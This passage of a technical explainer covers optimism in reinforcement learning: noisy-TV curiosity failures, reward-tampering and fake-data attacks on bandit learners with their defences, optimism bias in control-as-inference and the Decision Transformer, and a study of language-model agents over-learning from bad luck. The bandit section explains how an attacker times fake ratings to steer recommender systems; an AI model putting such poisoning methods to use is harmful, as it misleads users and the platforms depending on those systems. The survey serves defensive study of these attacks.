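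An earlier design, inverse dynamics features, keeps only the parts of an image that help identify the agent's last action, so it filters out a television playing in the background. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that the filter fails if the agent has a remote control, because the picture then depends on the agent's actions.

### Competing designs on one grid

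In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several intrinsic rewards on a 30 × 30 grid where each cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in one half always show the same picture, while cells in the other half show a new one on every visit, with each pixel set by a coin flip. The agents started on the random side of the border and took 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang then measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half, averaging over five runs.

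| Intrinsic reward | Error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the picture | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that guessed ½ for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. The agent rewarded for raw prediction error did no better, so it learned essentially nothing about the half where learning was possible.

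Random network distillation (RND) drops the assumption that the world is predictable. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is the bonus. The target for a given observation never changes, so the error falls as the agent sees more observations like it. The method often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and it was the first to beat the average human score on the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

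RND still relies on the assumption that unfamiliar observations are worth having, and every frame of static is unfamiliar. On the grid, it did well with the agent's position as input, but almost as badly as raw prediction error with the picture. Its resistance to noise therefore depended on which input the designer chose.

Visit-count methods also do without prediction, giving the agent a bonus such as 1/n or 1/√n for a state it has visited n times. This assumes that the agent can recognise a state when it returns, and that all states are equally worth visiting. Two hundred pixels can form about 10^60 pictures, so an agent that counted pictures would almost never see the same one twice. Bhaskara and Wang counted positions instead and still got a poor result. They point out that a count bonus spreads visits without regard to what is learnable. But RND given the position works much like a soft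 count and scored far better, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* mentions other grid worlds where counting reliably avoided the television, so the low rank of counting may be particular to this test.

Learning progress rewards the agent for the amount its error falls, so it doesn't assume that a large error means there is something to learn. Schmidhuber proposed both this reward and the raw-error version in 1991. The one-step version compares the error on a single observation before and after a single update, so it is very noisy. Here it did worse than random moves, though random moves are unusually effective on a grid without walls.

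Curiosity-Critic replaces the single measurement with a second model, the critic, that learns how much error usually remains after an update. The reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate. Learning how hard a picture is to predict is easier than learning the picture, and by step 400 the critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise level. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high, so the agent keeps returning and collects the data that corrects the estimate. In the last 5,000 steps the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random moves. Bhaskara and Wang have tested it only on this grid.

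In their formula, rewarding raw prediction error is the same as subtracting a noise estimate of zero, which assumes that the world has no randomness.

### Larger worlds

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) made learning progress work with camera images. Their method, learning progress monitoring, trains an error model to estimate the average error that the previous version of the prediction model would have made. The reward is that estimate minus the current error. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that this reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing.

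In a test with handwritten digits, a 0 always led to the same 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to about zero after roughly 150 steps. An earlier method that estimates and subtracts the noise took about 400 steps, and during that time it gave the random transition a higher reward, so an agent would have favoured it.

Hou and colleagues also built a maze with 2,176 states in which standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Their agent visited 1,340 states, the most of any method. Without the noise, a rival did best with 1,276. In a version of MountainCar, a task about driving a car out of a valley, an extra action froze the car and returned random readings. This noise reduced coverage of the possible states from 76.5% to 67.0% for their method, learning progress monitoring, and from 90.9% to 12.8% for inverse dynamics features.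 Without the noise, several rivals explored more than learning progress monitoring.

The closest rival under noise, at 61.0%, was an ensemble method, in which the agent trains several prediction models on the same experience and earns a reward where they disagree. After enough coin flips, all the models predict ½ and the reward disappears. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) refines this idea for agents that plan by imagining about 15 steps ahead. Its conditional information gain reward subtracts what earlier steps of the plan would already reveal, so a plan is not rewarded twice for exploring the same corridor.

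They compared it with six other methods on twelve tasks, five of which included a noisy television. In the three noisy grid worlds, five of the six others, including RND, almost never succeeded. The exception was Plan2Explore, which also rewards disagreement. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. In a button-pressing puzzle with noise, RND kept most of its coverage, and in one grid world without noise, another method succeeded about twice as often as the new one. Joseph and colleagues describe ensemble methods as immune to the television by construction, but this holds only once the models have converged. In the MountainCar test, the ensemble's coverage had dropped by a third.

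### More noise, smaller bonus

Noise should lower the reward for exploring, and *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) proves this for slot machines. Each machine's average payout drifts over time, and each payout also includes random noise. Suppose an agent can either keep playing one machine or retire permanently on a fixed salary. The salary that would make the two options equally good is the machine's expected payout plus a bonus equal to the value of what the agent might learn by playing.

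Piray proves that, for a given amount of current uncertainty, this optimal bonus never rises as the noise increases. An agent with a clean signal could add noise to it and imitate any strategy available to an agent with a noisy signal, so the noisy agent's options are worth no more than the clean agent's. A second theorem shows that the bonus never falls when the payout drifts faster, because drift keeps creating something new to learn.

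If a machine does not drift and the agent's uncertainty about its average payout has a variance of 1, observing one payout with a noise variance of 1 cuts the agent's variance to 0.5. If the noise variance is 9, the agent's variance falls only to 0.9.

The UCB rule that Piray tested sets its bonus by total uncertainty, whatever its source. With four machines that differed mainly in noise, UCB had a regret of 100.1 and Thompson sampling 104.8. An agent that never explored did better, at 84.5. Piray's own rule, CAUSE, which gives noisy machines a smaller bonus, had a regret of 74.0. When the machines differed in drift instead, never exploring did worst, with a regret of 323.3, compared with 139.5 for UCB and 103.3 for CAUSE.

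### Optimism or a bad measure of uncertainty

An agent rewarded for raw prediction error can keep watching a noisy television even if its world model is perfect. It may already model every pixel as a fair coin flip and expect its predictions to get no better. The designer, not the agent, made the hopeful assumption that prediction error measures what is left to learn.

Unlike a curiosity reward based on prediction error, the optimism in UCB1 and R-MAX depends on how often the agent has tried an action, however random the outcomes are. Neither agent would therefore stay with a coin whose flips earned nothing. The noisy television problem is mostly a failure of measurement, because a bonus that tracked only learnable uncertainty would fade as the agent watched.

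Noise can still cause problems for optimistic agents. Piray's results show that it can make UCB explore wastefully. R-MAX also has to recognise the states it has visited. If every frame of static counted as a new state, the agent would always have another state to investigate that it assumed would give the maximum reward.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, compared RND with SGCRL, an algorithm whose exploration they liken to R-MAX. SGCRL initially treats almost every place as similar to its goal, then lowers the similarity of places it visits without finding the goal. In one room of a four-room maze, the agent's observations included a random number that changed at every step. The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as the SGCRL agent, even after it had found the goal. Yet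 its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for SGCRL.

They then replaced the random number with a non-random extra dimension, which the agent could move along freely but did not need for the task. The RND agent still explored 65% of the enlarged maze, against 40% for SGCRL. A perfect measure of learnable uncertainty would not have prevented this exploration, because the extra space was new and learnable.

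## Tampering with the rewards of an optimistic learner

Someone who can alter the rewards an agent records can mislead it on purpose, whereas a noisy television does so by accident. This takes surprisingly little tampering in the slot-machine problem, where optimism has its strongest guarantees.

Suppose a learner picks one of K arms in each of T rounds and sees only that arm's reward. Companies use such learners to choose which news articles and advertisements to show. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) adds an attacker who sees each pick and its reward, and who can change the reward before the learner records it. The attacker wants the learner to pick one inferior arm, the target, in nearly every round, while keeping the total size of the changes small.

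### Why a small lie lasts

The attacker needs far less tampering to make the other arms look bad than to make the target arm look better than it is. The learner rarely picks arms that look bad, and the attacker has to alter their rewards only when it does. If the attacker inflated the target's rewards instead, the learner would keep picking the target and the attacker would have to inflate the reward every time, so the total tampering would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. An optimistic learner corrects its overestimates by acting on them, but it has a much weaker way of correcting underestimates.

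In UCB, only the exploration bonus can bring the learner back to an arm that looks bad. Jun and colleagues attacked a version with a bonus of 3σ√(ln t / n), where σ measures the noise in the rewards, t is the round and n is the number of times the learner has picked the arm. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the learner has picked the best arm once. The arm's bonus is 0.64 at round 100, 0.91 at round 10,000 and 1.20 at round 10 million, and it would not double again until about round 10^28. If the attacker lowers that first reward to 1.3 below the target arm's average, the learner will probably stay away for all 10 million rounds. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes this simple attack for an attacker who knows the total number of rounds in advance.

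Jun and colleagues' attacker knows neither T nor the true averages. Whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts just enough to keep that arm's recorded average below the target's by a set margin, Δ₀, plus an allowance for chance. With high probability, the learner picks each non-target arm at most 2 + 9(σ/Δ₀)² ln T times, and the total amount subtracted grows only in proportion to ln T. In one simulation with two arms, the learner picked the inferior arm in all but 2 of 10 million rounds. Without the attack, it picked that arm 156 times.

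Zuo later expanded the paper as *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, which contains an attack that changes the rewards less in total. The margin grows exponentially with each pick of an arm, so the learner gives up on the arm after about ½ ln ln T picks, which rounds up to 2 for 10 million rounds. The total change to the rewards grows roughly as √ln T, and Zuo proves that it can't grow more slowly in any successful attack on UCB. With two arms whose averages differ by Δ, an attacker who changes the rewards by less than Δ + 0.22σ√ln T − 1 in total will probably fail, because the learner still picks the better arm in more than one round in 26. This bound is useful mainly for its growth rate, since with Δ and σ both at 0.1 it is still negative at 10 million rounds.

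### Attackers with less control

Few attackers can rewrite rewards at will. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, studied one who can only switch the learner's pick to another arm. The learner gets a genuine reward but credits it to the wrong arm. By redirecting picks to whichever arm seems worst, the attacker can promote any target except the worst arm with on the order of ln T switches over T rounds. The worst arm is an exception because no switch can make another arm look worse than it. Liu and Lai prove that when the worst arm is the target, an attacker limited to on the order of ln T switches cannot stop UCB from picking other arms on the order of T^α times, for any α below 9/(64K), where K is the number of arms. This is little protection in practice, because with ten arms α is at most 0.014, and T^α is about 1.3 after 10 million rounds.

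A restaurant owner can't edit customers' ratings but can open fake accounts. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, therefore let the attacker add false records, each within the valid range of ratings. Under UCB, a bad fake review lowers an arm's average and also shrinks its bonus, because UCB counts the fake as a real observation. In a test with ratings of ten films and a million records, the attack made UCB choose the least popular film 99.68% of the time. When the same number of fakes were added at random times, UCB chose that film only 0.02% of the time, so an attacker has to time the fakes well.

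In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who can plant fakes only in the historical data a company loads before launch. If the target's true average is well above the lowest possible rating, a number of fakes proportional to K ln T is enough. If its average is at the bottom, the number grows as T^(2/3)(K ln T)^(1/3). In that case the attacker can't make a rival look worse than the target, so it has to add bad reviews to each rival until the rival's bonus is tiny. It uses about two-thirds of its fakes to praise the target. For ten arms, rewards between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and 10 million rounds, their formula gives about 600,000 fakes. Praise is also a common tactic in practice. Zeng and colleagues mention Amazon sellers who refunded buyers in exchange for five-star reviews.

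### Whether optimism is to blame

Jun and colleagues also attacked epsilon-greedy, a learner that is not optimistic. It usually picks the arm with the best average reward so far, but it picks an arm at random with a small probability that shrinks as 1/t. The total change the attack made to the rewards was again on the order of ln T. In 10,000 rounds, epsilon-greedy picked the inferior target arm 9,994 times, compared with 6 times without the attack.

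Every learner that does well in an honest world has this weakness, whether or not it is optimistic. Such a learner soon stops picking arms that look inferior, so an attacker who makes the good arms look inferior rarely has to alter a reward. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) state the general result, adapted from earlier work, in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. If a learner's regret is R when nobody interferes, some attack with a budget proportional to R can make its regret grow in proportion to T.

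Optimism could still reduce the amount of tampering an attack needs. In the first version of the paper, Zuo suggested that UCB is "perhaps the most easily exploitable" algorithm compared with randomised ones such as epsilon-greedy. The expanded version drops the remark from its conclusion, and its results support only part of it. Attacking epsilon-greedy does take more tampering, at least on the order of ln T. But Thompson sampling is also randomised, and attacking it takes about √ln T, as with UCB. In Zuo's simulations with a gap of 1 and a million rounds, attacking UCB took less tampering than attacking Thompson sampling when σ was 0.1 (2.4 compared with 13.9), but more when σ was 2 (30.7 compared with 25.0).

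Attacking epsilon-greedy takes more total change to the rewards because it returns to every arm on a schedule, however bad the arm looks, and the attacker has to alter the reward at each visit. UCB and Thompson sampling return only when the recorded rewards leave some chance that the arm is best. UCB's bonus still offers more protection than no exploration at all, since a learner that always picked the arm with the best average so far would abandon a good arm after one sufficiently low reward and never return. The √ln T in Zuo's lower bound comes from the change in rewards needed to overcome this bonus.

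All these learners mistakenly trust the recorded rewards. UCB's confidence interval allows for unlucky rewards but not false ones. In the terms of the bridge example, the designer assumed accurate records in every world model in M, and the optimist chooses the best model from a set that leaves out the real world. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, call the standard bandit model "overoptimistic" because it assumes that all rewards come from the same distribution. The designer's assumption can fail without malice. In one of the paper's examples, construction next door makes a restaurant less appealing for a while. People's ratings can also be biased, for example towards flattery.

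### Defences and what they cost

Lykouris and colleagues built the first bandit algorithm designed to withstand a limited amount of corruption, C. It runs several learners in parallel, ranging from fast but fragile to slow but robust. It uses the slower learners only occasionally and at random, so they receive only a small share of the false rewards. Their results can therefore override those of the faster learners. In the regret bound, C multiplies the usual terms.

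In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) reduced this to a separate term of order KC. Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), works in periods of increasing length and bases its choices in each period only on rewards from the one before, so older corrupted rewards lose their influence. It also never permanently drops an arm.

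Both algorithms rely on the attacker choosing the false rewards before knowing which arm the learner will pick. Jun and colleagues' attacker chooses afterwards, so picking at random no longer dilutes the false rewards. For this stronger attacker, Wang and colleagues widen each arm's confidence interval by C/n, the most that changes totalling C can shift the average of n rewards. In effect, this adds the tampered worlds to M. With C = 100, the extra width is 2 after 50 picks of an arm, which exceeds the whole range of rewards, and 0.1 after 1,000. The learner must therefore keep testing every arm for much longer. This adds regret of order KC, which Wang and colleagues prove no algorithm can avoid.

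Liu and Lai's defence against switched picks also makes UCB more optimistic. It first plays each arm 2A times, where A is an upper limit on the number of switches, and then uses a larger bonus that covers the worst effect the switches could have had. In a simulation with ten arms, 10 million rounds and A = 3,000, the opening phase took 60,000 rounds. The learner then did almost as well under attack as ordinary UCB did when it was not attacked.

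However, the designer may not know the attacker's budget, C. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for that case has a regret of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms, so a budget of order √T can still ruin it. For 10 million rounds, √T is about 3,200 and ln T is about 16, so the attack now needs a much larger budget but is still possible.

Zuo's smoothed responses don't require an estimate of the attacker's budget. Most of the time, the simplest version picks the arm with the highest average reward, and it picks each other arm with a fixed probability ρ. If the attacker's budget grows more slowly than T, genuine rewards eventually outweigh the corrupted ones. But the learner keeps picking inferior arms, so its regret grows in proportion to T even if nobody attacks.

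Zuo tested this with a good arm that gives a reward of 1 in half of all rounds, a worse arm that does so in a fifth of them, and an attacker who can erase 1,000 of the good arm's rewards. If ρ is 0.05, the attacker runs out of erasures after about 40,000 rounds, and the good arm's average needs about 27,000 more to overtake the worse arm's. If ρ is 0.2, the whole recovery takes about 17,000 rounds, but the learner then keeps using a fifth of its picks on the worse arm. The learner loses less reward with the higher ρ over 100,000 rounds (about 9,000 compared with 19,500), but more over a million (about 63,000 compared with 33,000). Jun and colleagues' version of UCB, with σ = 0.5, would lose about 30,000 in the first 100,000 rounds, and the attacker would need to erase only about 280 rewards.

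| Defence | Attacker chooses the change | Must know a limit on the attack | Cost to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | Before the pick | No | Extra regret of order KC |
| Wider intervals (Wang and colleagues) | After the pick | Yes | Extra regret of order KC |
| Phased version (Wang and colleagues) | After the pick | No | Regret of order √(KT) + KC² |
| Larger bonus (Liu and Lai) | After the pick, by switching arms | Yes | Regret of order ln T or A, whichever is larger |
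| Smoothed response (Zuo) | After the pick | No | A fixed share of the reward, even without an attack |

Optimistic algorithms can also be robust in linear bandits. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), early robust versions of OFUL, the standard optimistic algorithm, did not achieve the best possible regret, but a 2022 version did. That version weights each observation according to its uncertainty. Its regret is of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features that describe an action.

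*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) achieved the same rate in a harder problem, where an adversary also chooses the true rewards. Its algorithm picks actions at random instead of optimistically. Standard algorithms of this kind estimate an action's value by dividing its reward by the probability of picking it. An attacker can wait until the algorithm picks an action that had a probability of 0.01, and each unit of change to that reward then shifts the estimate by 100. Di and Gu's estimates avoid this amplification, but for general sets of actions their method takes too much computation to be practical.

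Both results require the learner to know the budget C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that an upper limit on C is enough, though a limit well above C can increase the regret bound. If a learner knows no such limit and achieves the usual d√T regret when nobody tampers with the rewards, an attacker with a budget of order √T, up to logarithms, can make its regret grow in proportion to T.

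## Treating luck as something the agent can choose

An agent can know every probability exactly and receive only accurate rewards, and still plan as if chance events will turn out in its favor. This happens when it supposes that it succeeded and works out which actions would have led to that success. If the success depended partly on luck, the agent may choose actions that need the same luck again.

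### Inferring actions from success

Researchers call this approach control as inference. Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that the approach is appealing because it turns planning into a question about probabilities, which programmers can answer with many existing tools.

The method adds an invented variable O to each time step, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal". The designer ties its probability to the reward r for taking action a in state s:

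p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

This is a valid probability only if rewards are never positive, but the designer can ensure that by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward. The agent then assumes that O = 1 at every step and infers from this how likely each action is.

Let β(s, a) be the probability that every step from now on is optimal if the agent takes action a in state s, and let β(s′) be the same probability from the next state s′, before the agent has picked an action there. Then

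β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) · E[β(s′)]

where E is the average over the possible next states. Writing Q for log β(s, a) and V for log β(s′), and taking logarithms, gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

If the world contains no chance, each action leads to only one possible next state, so the logarithm and the exponential cancel and Q = r + V(s′), as in ordinary planning. With chance, an ordinary planner would use the average, E[V(s′)], but the exponential lets one very good outcome outweigh many bad ones.

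### A gamble worth 1 that scores 7.70

Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 5 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The gamble is worth 1 on average, but its score is

log(0.1 · e¹⁰ + 0.9 · e⁰) ≈ 7.70

The sure reward scores 5. If the agent initially considers both actions equally likely, it infers that it should gamble with 94% probability.

Subtracting 10 from every reward shows why, because the exponentials then become probabilities. A win counts as optimal with probability 1, the sure reward with probability 0.0067 and a loss with probability 0.00005. The gamble therefore leads to an "optimal" result about 10% of the time, roughly 15 times as often as the sure reward. If the gamble did lead to an "optimal" result, the probability that it won is 99.96%. That inference is correct, but it is a mistake to plan as if the gamble had a 99.96% chance of winning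 when its actual chance is 10%.

Levine describes the agent as assuming that it can influence the world's probabilities but is penalized for doing so. Here it raises the chance of winning to 99.96%, which would make the gamble worth almost 10, but incurs a penalty of 2.30 for departing from the true odds. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the improbability, so the gamble would still score 5.40 with a 1% chance of winning. The sure reward scores higher only when that chance is below 0.67%, whereas an expected-value agent would choose the sure reward whenever the chance was below 50%.

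The choice also depends on the units of reward. If the designer divided every reward by 10, the gamble would score 0.16 and the sure reward 0.5, so the agent would prefer the sure reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 would give the gamble a score of 97.7, close to its best case of 100. An expected-value agent would choose the same way in any units.

UCRL2 becomes less optimistic as it collects data, but the gambling agent would not, because it already knows the odds and is optimistic about randomness that more data cannot reduce. A million more plays would confirm the 10% odds and leave the score at 7.70, so changing the score would require a different planning rule.

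### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine removes the bias by requiring the agent to plan with the world's true probabilities and letting it vary only its own policy. The equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The gamble now scores 1, and the agent takes the sure reward with 98% probability. V is still weighted towards the best of the agent's own actions, which is reasonable because the agent controls them. The repaired method approximates the original inference but makes better decisions than the exact version.

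Researchers who design planners this way are still working on the problem. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) lists "optimistic inference" as a known challenge. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) describes a correction that penalises plans for relying on fortunate outcomes. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the invented variables and infers whole policies instead of sequences of events.

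### Imitating the gamblers who won

An agent can make the same mistake without calculating any probabilities of success. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, is a sequence model that learns from a log of past runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how it works. In training, the model learns to predict each action from the recent states and actions and from the return, which is the total reward still to come in that run. An operator then specifies a target return, and the model produces the actions that usually went with such a return. After each step, the program reduces the target by the reward just received.

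Suppose the log holds 200 runs of the choice above. The player took the sure 5 in 100 of them and gambled in the other 100, winning 10 times and losing 90. If the operator asks for a return of 10, the only matching runs are the 10 wins, so the model gambles every time and earns 1 on average. It has correctly learned that every run that returned 10 was a gamble, but the 90 losses have no effect on its choice.

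The approach was attractive because it replaced a difficult kind of training with simple prediction, and it did well on the standard tests. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, pointed out that those tests involved little or no chance. Under those conditions, repeating the actions that once led to a high return will produce it again.

"You Can't Count on Luck" shows that even a modest request can go wrong. In its gambling game, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time, but its average return is −2.5. An agent trained on random play and asked for a return of 1 would pick the bad gamble a third of the time, because a third of the runs that earned 1 had used it. Its average return would be −0.17, however much data it had.

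Paster and colleagues also proved that, given unlimited data, such an agent can reliably deliver what the operator requests only if knowing that a run met the target gives no information about how its chance events turned out. A return of 10 fails this condition because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

ESPER, a proposed remedy, changes what the operator asks for. It sorts the runs into groups, training the sorting so that a run's group helps predict the agent's actions but not the world's responses. It then replaces each run's return with its group's average and trains the model on those averages. In the 200-run log, the runs that gambled would form one group with an average of 1, and the others would form a group with an average of 5. An operator who asked for 5 would get the sure reward, and no group would have an average of 10.

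In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where chance decides which tiles appear, the best return-conditioned agent won 57% of games and ESPER won 81%. Training the return-conditioned agent on all five million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not help. In Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to defend one column, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1. The paper gives conflicting scores for the return-conditioned agent, 0.8 and at most 0.2, both lower than ESPER's. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds, and its training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

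### A car that expects the road to clear

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies the problem in simulated driving. In its simplest test, a car follows another along a straight road for up to ten seconds. Half the time, the car in front brakes hard at the last possible moment, and the rest of the time it speeds away. The following car can't tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance travelled and loses 100 if it crashes.

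| Driver | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best recorded driver's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Plain imitation of the data | 58.0 | 100% |
| Villaflor and colleagues' method | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best recorded driver | 78.6 | 100% |

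With the highest target return, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the car in front braked. The highest returns in the data came from runs in which that car sped away, so the model drove as if the car always would. A lower target prevented the crashes but made the model drive too slowly when the road was clear. A hand-tuned target did better, but Villaflor and colleagues found its value quite arbitrary and expected that choosing one would be hard in a more complex setting.

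Their own method trains one model of the driver's behaviour and another of the world's responses. It combines up to 16 driving styles with up to 16 possible futures and picks the style whose worst future is best. This is the pessimist's rule, applied to chance events instead of unknown facts. An agent using it would correctly refuse the gamble above, but would also choose a sure 5 over a 90% chance of 10.

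The evidence from more realistic driving is weaker. On routes through a simulated town with dense traffic, their method succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the Decision Transformer with the highest target. But the Decision Transformer's success rate varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs, and it reached 96.0% with a hand-tuned target. Another method, which estimates values cautiously, reached 99.0%.

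### The case for conditioning on success

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, argues that conditioning on success is sound and that failures like these come from defining success poorly. The argument matters beyond the Decision Transformer because language model developers often generate many answers, keep those that pass a test, and train the model to imitate them.

Suppose every run ends in success or failure and the aim is to succeed as often as possible. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the runs, Q(s, a) the chance of success after action a in state s, and V(s) the average chance of success in that state. These are now plain probabilities, not logarithms. By Bayes' rule, the policy that imitates the successful runs is

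π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as common. Some poor actions succeed by luck, and the new policy imitates those too, but better actions contribute more successes. Russo proves that the chance of success never falls in any state, and that its relative increase is at least

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q / mean of Q)²

with both figures taken over the actions that π₀ chooses. I(s), which Russo calls action-influence, also equals a standard measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. So the policy changes very little where the choice of action makes little difference. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and π₀ picks them equally often, one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is only 1% of the possible gain. Conditioning of this kind errs towards caution, and a developer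 can detect the problem by comparing the two policies without running the new one.

Returns such as 0, 5 and 10 first have to be converted into successes and failures. Russo's faithful method scales returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each run a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The 200-run log would then contain about 50 successes from the sure reward and 10 from the gamble. A policy that imitates these successes takes the sure reward 83% of the time, which raises the average return from 3 to 4.33. After a second round, it takes the sure reward 96% of the time.

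If the designer instead counts only returns above 5 as successes, the sure reward never qualifies, so the new policy always gambles and the average return falls from 3 to 1. The data and the conditioning step have not changed. Control as inference creates a similar mismatch because its exponential gives a return of 5 a success probability of 0.0067, while the faithful method gives it 0.5.

A strict threshold can also help. Russo considers 100 slot machines, one of which reliably pays about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold favours the reliable machine more strongly than faithful labels do, but a threshold that is too high favours the volatile machines and performs worse than the original policy.

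Rawat found little harm from return conditioning in a simulated shop that sold perishable stock under random demand. The Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the optimal return and plain imitation earned 96.8%. The conditions were favourable because the logged prices were nearly optimal and the target return was close to what an optimal policy would earn. When the logged prices were mostly random, the Decision Transformer fell to about 86%, while plain imitation stayed above 95%.

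Russo's guarantee requires the success label to match the real objective and the new policy to reproduce the successful actions exactly, so most of the analysis leaves out errors from limited data and imperfect training. The guarantee also covers only improvement, so the new policy may not be the best one. An action that π₀ never takes keeps a probability of zero, and repeated rounds could stall on a poor policy. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) has since examined how repeated rounds converge.

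Russo addresses a mostly different question from Paster and colleagues. In the gambling game, the agent asked for a return of 1 earned −0.17, which missed the target but beat the random player it learned from. Paster and colleagues' 2022 warning applies to an operator who expects to receive the requested return, while Russo's result is reassuring for a designer who labels success faithfully and wants only to improve on past behaviour.

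### Lessons written after bad luck

Language-model agents can also learn from outcomes by writing a lesson into memory after one task and reading it before the next. If chance decided the outcome, the lesson may lead the agent to change a decision that was right. Psychologists call this mistake outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

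In October 2026, Nakayashiki (*Lessons from Luck*, 2026) tested 11 language models for this failure on 256 invented office tasks. Each task offered two tools at the same cost. A log showed that one had succeeded in 80–93% of its past runs and the other in 50–70%. A scripted earlier run used one of the tools, and the experimenter decided whether it succeeded or failed. The model wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the earlier result and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

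A single failure should hardly affect which tool a model chooses. In one sample log, the better tool had succeeded 202 times out of 240 (84.2%), and one more failure would lower its success rate to 83.8%, still well above the other tool's 60.4%. But after a chance failure of the better tool, models that read a lesson about the failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models that instead read an irrelevant memory item, or a lesson written as if the run had succeeded, chose it only 0.4% of the time.

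Models rarely made the opposite error of trusting a bad tool after a lucky success. After such a success, they chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant item. So in this experiment the agents, unlike the Decision Transformer, did not expect good luck to repeat, but they did treat bad luck as something a different choice would have avoided.

The failure lessons increased choices of the worse tool by 18.1 percentage points when the log had no information about whether failures were independent, and by 4.2 points when they were described in it as independent. Switching tools is clearly a mistake only when failures are known to be independent. Otherwise, a recent failure might signal a fault that is still there.

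Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after reading a lesson about a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One of Qwen's lessons was to try the other tool if the first one failed during a run. In the next session, Qwen applied that advice to its first choice in a new run.

ReasoningBank's instructions may contribute, because they require the model to work out why a run failed and how to prevent the failure, which presumes that something was wrong with the decision. Nakayashiki tried adding a note that the model should judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, and the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a single instruction for both successes and failures that also allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change. Neither change worked for every model. The experiment included no failures that indicated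 a real fault, so these instructions might make an agent slower to abandon a broken tool.

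## Learning from fixed data and assuming the worst

The Decision Transformer learns from a log of past runs and cannot try anything out during training, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as natural uses for it. Nobody can simulate patients or students accurately, and an agent that experimented on real ones could do serious harm early on, when it knows least. Learning from a log of normal operations avoids this danger. But the agent's overly optimistic guesses go uncorrected, because nobody tests them until the agent is in use.

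### The best of a hundred guesses

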